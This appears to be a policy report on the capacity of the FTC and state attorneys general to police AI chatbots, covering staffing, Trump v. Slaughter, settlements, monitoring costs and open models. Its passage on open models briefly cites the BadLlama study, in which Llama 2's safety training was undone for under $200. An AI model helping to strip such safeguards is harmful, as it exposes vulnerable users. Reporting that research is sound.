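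In the 2025 fiscal year the FTC filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court and nine in its own administrative system. That is about one new case for every nine people who work directly on consumer protection. The agency also checked whether about 1,700 defendants in more than 360 matters were obeying its orders. Its enforcement unit has 59 people. If the unit did all of this work, that was about six matters per person.

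The FTC has duties under more than 80 laws, so its work on chatbots competes with its other work for staff and money. In May 2026 it also began enforcing the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours from a request to remove sexual images posted without a person's consent. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes a new complaints website and a search for qualified staff to enforce that law. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency was focused on "pocketbook issues" such as rent, concert tickets and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

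### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the two-member commission

The FTC is supposed to have five commissioners, with no more than three from one party, but it has two, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. In November 2026 President Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige as a third Republican, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for December 1, according to *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing* (Godoy, 2026).

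Trump had fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The FTC Act let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Slaughter sued to get her job back.

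The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three, holding in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the limit on removing FTC commissioners violates the separation of powers. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had seen the FTC as a body that mostly assisted Congress and the courts. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that today's FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. He called this executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. Slaughter argued that Congress could reasonably protect some officials from removal and had relied on the 1935 decision when designing agencies. Roberts replied that her test would let Congress take most federal departments out of the president's control.

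The ruling doesn't change Section 5, and the FTC can still sue any AI company. But a commissioner can now lose the job for supporting a case that the White House dislikes, so a company under investigation has more reason to lobby the president. A president who wanted action on chatbots could also get it quickly. Orders that last 10 or 20 years are the most uncertain, because each new president can decide how strictly the agency enforces them.

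Career staff may also have less job protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's broad language might give presidents more power to remove ordinary federal employees, though other precedents still protect them. An engineer who could earn much more at an AI company might take a government job partly for its security, so even doubt about that security could make hiring harder.

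A commission without Democrats also publishes fewer objections. In the Rytr case, the agency reversed itself a year later for the reasons the dissenters had given. If today's FTC closes an investigation of a chatbot company, no commissioner is likely to explain publicly why it should have stayed open.

### State offices and their technology units

The attorneys general's offices vary widely in size. California's has more than 4,500 employees, Texas's about 4,000, and New York's roughly 1,800, including more than 700 lawyers. Connecticut's has about 200 lawyers. These totals overstate the staff available for consumer protection, because the offices also defend state agencies in court and prosecute some crimes, and a large share of the Texas staff collects child support.

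All four have specialists in technology or privacy. California created a privacy unit in 2012, and Connecticut created a permanent privacy department in 2015. New York has a Bureau of Internet and Technology and data scientists who support other units. In 2024 Texas set up a privacy team that it expected to be among the largest in the country. These teams have won large cases about data, but they consist mainly of lawyers, who would need help to measure how often a chatbot encourages self-harm.

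Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, since 2024. The office studies AI and lets companies try products under relaxed rules, so its staff may understand chatbots well but not be responsible for suing anyone.

### What states gain and lose by working together

States can share the work on cases that none of them could afford alone. The attorneys general of 29 states brought the case against Meta that went to trial in August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey leading, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). A coalition can hire one set of experts and question each witness once. The company also has more to lose when many states sue together. Meta calculated that it could owe up to $1.4 trillion in penalties if it lost.

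Meta agreed to pay $75 million in legal fees as part of the settlement, nearly two-fifths of the FTC's planned consumer protection budget for 2026. That amount is a rough guide to the cost of a long case against a very large company, as the states may have spent more or less.

A coalition has to agree on terms, and a state with a strong case may do better alone. New Mexico, which sued Meta separately, won a $375 million verdict and another $567 million to repair the harm. The two awards total about $440 per resident, if both survive any appeal. The guaranteed part of the national settlement comes to about $40 per resident of the participating states and territories, spread over ten years. But New Mexico had to risk losing at trial, and a small office can't take that risk with every company.

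States also share money through the National Association of Attorneys General, which holds funds from past settlements and makes grants for new cases. Texas, Missouri and Montana left the association in 2022, partly because they objected to how it handled those funds. A state that depends on a shared fund may have to choose cases that the other states like.

A state can instead hire private lawyers who take a share of whatever it recovers. This costs taxpayers nothing if the case fails. Texas caps the fee at 35% of the recovery or four times the value of the hours worked, whichever is less, and it values an hour at no more than $1,000. A firm that worked 20,000 hours could receive up to $80 million.

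A firm paid this way earns nothing extra for a better safety test or a stricter limit on harmful answers, so it may prefer a settlement with more money and weaker terms. It may also steer the state towards rich companies and away from small, dangerous ones. Corruption is also a risk. Dan Morales, a former Texas attorney general, went to prison after trying to get a friend a share of the legal fees from the state's tobacco settlement. In 2010 the California Supreme Court allowed such contracts in public nuisance cases, provided that government lawyers control the important decisions, including whether to settle. That condition helps only if those lawyers have enough time and technical knowledge to overrule the firm.

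The FTC and the states can also sue together. In December 2025, 21 states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's case against Uber over subscriptions. Colorado received $1 million for its costs in a joint case about hidden rental fees. A joint case about a chatbot could combine the FTC's access to company records with the states' power to seek penalties for a first violation, if the FTC and the states wanted the same result.

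### How long a case takes

Agencies usually take years to get from their first questions to a binding order.

| Case | First known inquiry | Binding terms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's warnings, Italy | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Facebook's second FTC privacy order | March 2018 | April 2020 | 25 months |
| Meta and teenagers, state coalition | November 2021 | August 2026 | 57 months |
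| LabMD's data security, FTC | January 2010 | July 2016, overturned in 2018 | 78 months |
| OpenAI's earlier FTC investigation | July 2023 | None public | 41 months so far |

These cases suggest that company resistance and court approval slow a case down, though they aren't a random sample. DeepSeek offered commitments early, and most of them concerned warnings. Facebook negotiated an order, which a judge then took nine months to approve. Meta and LabMD contested their cases. In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people, among other things, and no complaint or settlement seems to have followed.

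AI companies replace their models much faster than this. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, about one replacement every two months. At that rate, a case as long as the Facebook one would span about 12 versions. The states announced their inquiry into Instagram before ChatGPT existed.

An old case can still be worth finishing. A penalty for what a company did three years ago may deter it from doing something similar, and an order can cover all its future models. But the evidence will mostly concern versions nobody uses any more, and the company will argue it has already fixed the problem. An agency that wants to protect current users therefore has to seek a temporary injunction, as Florida has done against OpenAI, or persuade the company to accept safeguards while the investigation continues.

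### Staffing the monitoring of ten providers

Suppose an agency itself checks ten chatbot providers every quarter, using the numbers in the earlier draft clause on self-harm. For each provider, it would grade 10,000 test conversations and 20,000 real ones. If the grader flags 1% of them, two clinicians would each read all 300 flagged conversations, spending 20 minutes on each, and a third would read the 25% on which they disagree.

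That comes to 225 hours of reading for each provider. Ten providers require 2,250 hours, or five full-time clinicians each working 450 hours a quarter. The agency also needs engineers to run the accounts and tests, and lawyers to obtain records and deal with the companies. The assumption in the table is one engineer and one lawyer or investigator for each provider, plus four more engineers if the agency tests five subjects, such as eating disorders and sexual conversations with minors, instead of self-harm alone.

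| Staff | Self-harm only | Five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 5 | 25 |
| Engineers | 10 | 14 |
| Lawyers and investigators | 10 | 10 |
| Managers and statisticians | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 55 |

The FTC's latest budget request averages about $239,000 in pay and benefits per employee. At that rate, the larger team would cost about $13 million a year. Its headcount would equal a tenth of the consumer protection staff the agency planned for 2026. Running and grading conversations on the five subjects would add $3 million if each conversation cost 50 cents in computing. The FTC could afford this if chatbots were a high priority, though it might struggle to hire the engineers.

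The estimate depends heavily on how often companies update their products. If each provider released five more versions a quarter and the agency ran the 10,000 tests on every one, the agency would need about 42 more clinicians for the five subjects. It would also need more lawyers once a company went to court.

Testing ten providers would cover the best-known chatbots but miss most companion apps. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps that were earning money worldwide in mid-2025. If an agency tested all of them with the same number of staff per provider, it would need more than 900 people for self-harm alone, far more than the FTC's entire consumer protection staff. It would have to choose which apps to test, probably starting with those that have the most child users or the most serious complaints.

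### Whether one order changes a market

Agencies have long relied on one case to influence many companies. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the FTC's settlements work much like court precedents. The agency publishes its complaints and orders, tends to treat similar practices consistently, and builds on its earlier cases. Privacy lawyers study each settlement and tell their clients to avoid the practices that led to it. Although nearly every company settles, the settlements together give the rest of the industry a fairly detailed set of rules.

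Solove and Hartzog are persuasive about how companies behave. Lawyers at other chatbot companies would read the first FTC order about self-harm. If it required tests of long conversations, some of those companies would start running them too.

The main objection is that a settlement binds only the company that signs it. Gus Hurwitz, a law professor, argued in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law* (2016) that real common law develops through disputes that both sides argue and a court decides. A company may settle because a trial would cost more, so its agreement doesn't show that the FTC was right. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel chain Wyndham over poor data security but agreed that earlier consent orders did little to tell the company what the law required. The court thought the FTC's complaints were more helpful because they describe the conduct the agency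 objects to.

The *LabMD* ruling exposed another weakness of copying settlements, because it cast doubt on all those with similar wording. If every state copied the first chatbot settlement, they would also copy its mistakes.

A settlement's influence also depends on whether other companies think the FTC could pursue them too. The FTC brings 49 new consumer protection cases a year across most of the economy, so a small app maker can reasonably expect the agency never to notice it.

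The Meta settlement uses money to try to extend its rules to competitors. Meta (2026) explains that about $5.3 billion of its payment depends on YouTube and TikTok each adopting a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and paying a matching amount. If both signed, Meta's own daily limit for teenagers would also fall to one hour per app, and its night block would start at 10 pm instead of midnight. Meta urged both companies to join, arguing that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

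Meta has a commercial interest in its competitors facing limits too, because it would otherwise lose teenagers' time to them. The states also have a strong reason to pursue both rivals. If each paid $5.3 billion, the states would collect about $16 billion more, including the rest of Meta's money.

A chatbot settlement could borrow the idea by allowing, for example, one harmful response per 1,000 conversations about self-harm at first, and one per 5,000 once two named competitors had accepted the same test. The company would then lose less business by agreeing first. However, a few large companies and attorneys general would in effect write rules for a whole industry without a legislative vote. They might also choose tests that only large companies can afford.

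### Small apps, foreign providers and open models

Small companies are hard to deter because they have little to lose. The FTC accused the robot toy maker Apitor of letting a third party in China collect children's locations. Their settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. The makers of a failing companion app can also shut it down and release a similar one under another name. An order can bind the owners personally, but the agency still has to notice the new app.

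Many small apps run on a larger company's model, so an agency might regulate them through that supplier. A single order requiring the supplier to cut off apps that fail a self-harm test could affect hundreds of products. But an app's own system prompt may cause the problem, and the supplier may see only part of the conversation.

American agencies have legal power over foreign companies that harm people in the United States. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 confirmed this for the FTC, though the act will expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it. Collecting a penalty is much harder when the company has no American staff or bank account. The FTC has sometimes pursued the businesses that connect foreign sellers to American customers. The British payment processor Paddle, for example, paid $5 million to settle claims that it had given deceptive foreign sellers access to the US card system.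 An agency could press app stores and payment companies to stop serving a companion app that ignores an order, provided it can show that those businesses knew about the problem or broke the law themselves.

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to police. A person can run one at home, where no company can see the conversation or update the model. The user can also remove its safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

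Consumer law still applies to a company that offers a downloadable model to the public as an app, and to a developer that makes false claims about the model's safety. It can do almost nothing about a teenager who downloads the model and runs it privately. Most people now use the apps because they are easier, so an agency that polices only the apps can still protect most users. Strict rules for the apps could push some of the most vulnerable users towards private models, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

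### Ways to add capacity

Outside auditors would take over most of the testing, and the companies would pay them. California's Adam's Law already requires audits of companies that offer chatbots to children. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark go further, proposing that governments set the required results and license private firms to check that companies achieve them. If auditors did the testing in the ten-provider example and the agency regraded a tenth of their work, the agency might need about 20 people instead of 55.

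Auditors can be too friendly to the companies that pay them, as the FTC's experience with Facebook suggests. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, therefore recommends a national body to accredit AI auditors and oversee their work. Letting the agency assign auditors to companies would also help, because auditors would have less reason to please a company that couldn't replace them.

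If companies had to report serious incidents, an agency would know where to look. Makers of consumer products must already tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may be seriously dangerous. A similar rule for chatbots could cover any death or serious injury that the company connects to a conversation. California and New York require large AI developers to report certain safety incidents, but those laws are mainly about catastrophic risks. Receiving reports would cost an agency little, though its staff would still have to read them. The rule could also reward companies for looking less carefully for harm, as could a penalty for each harmful response.

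Private lawsuits bring in lawyers whom the state doesn't pay. Individuals and families have filed more than 3,000 injury claims against social media companies, and school districts have filed about 1,300, according to Insurance Journal. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $6 million. Families' lawyers can demand internal documents and, as in Megan Garcia's case, test legal theories before an agency is ready to. But injured people can recover money only after the harm, their lawyers prefer cases with large damages, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. Trade groups also argue that fixed damages encourage weak claims over technical mistakes.

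A public testing institute could save 50 states from each building the same tests. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the White House's AI Action Plan supports this work. But the centre concentrates on national security, so it would need new instructions and clinical experts before it could test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. It also has no power to punish anyone, which may be partly why developers cooperate with it. They might become less open if it passed its results to the FTC.

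The most ambitious option is a specialist regulator. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a new commission to license and supervise the largest technology platforms, and Sam Altman told Congress he favoured an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Such a regulator could build its staff around engineers and examine a model before release, which consumer agencies rarely can. Opponents worry that licences would protect large companies from new competitors. Creating a federal regulator would also take years, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably remove its leaders at will.

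A state could create a smaller version sooner. California's voters set up a separate privacy agency in 2020 and guaranteed it at least $10 million a year, which is close to the cost of the 55-person team in the example above. A group of states could split a similar cost to hire one team and use its results in all their cases. Sharing a team would probably be the quickest way to add technical staff, because each attorney general could join without waiting for Congress.
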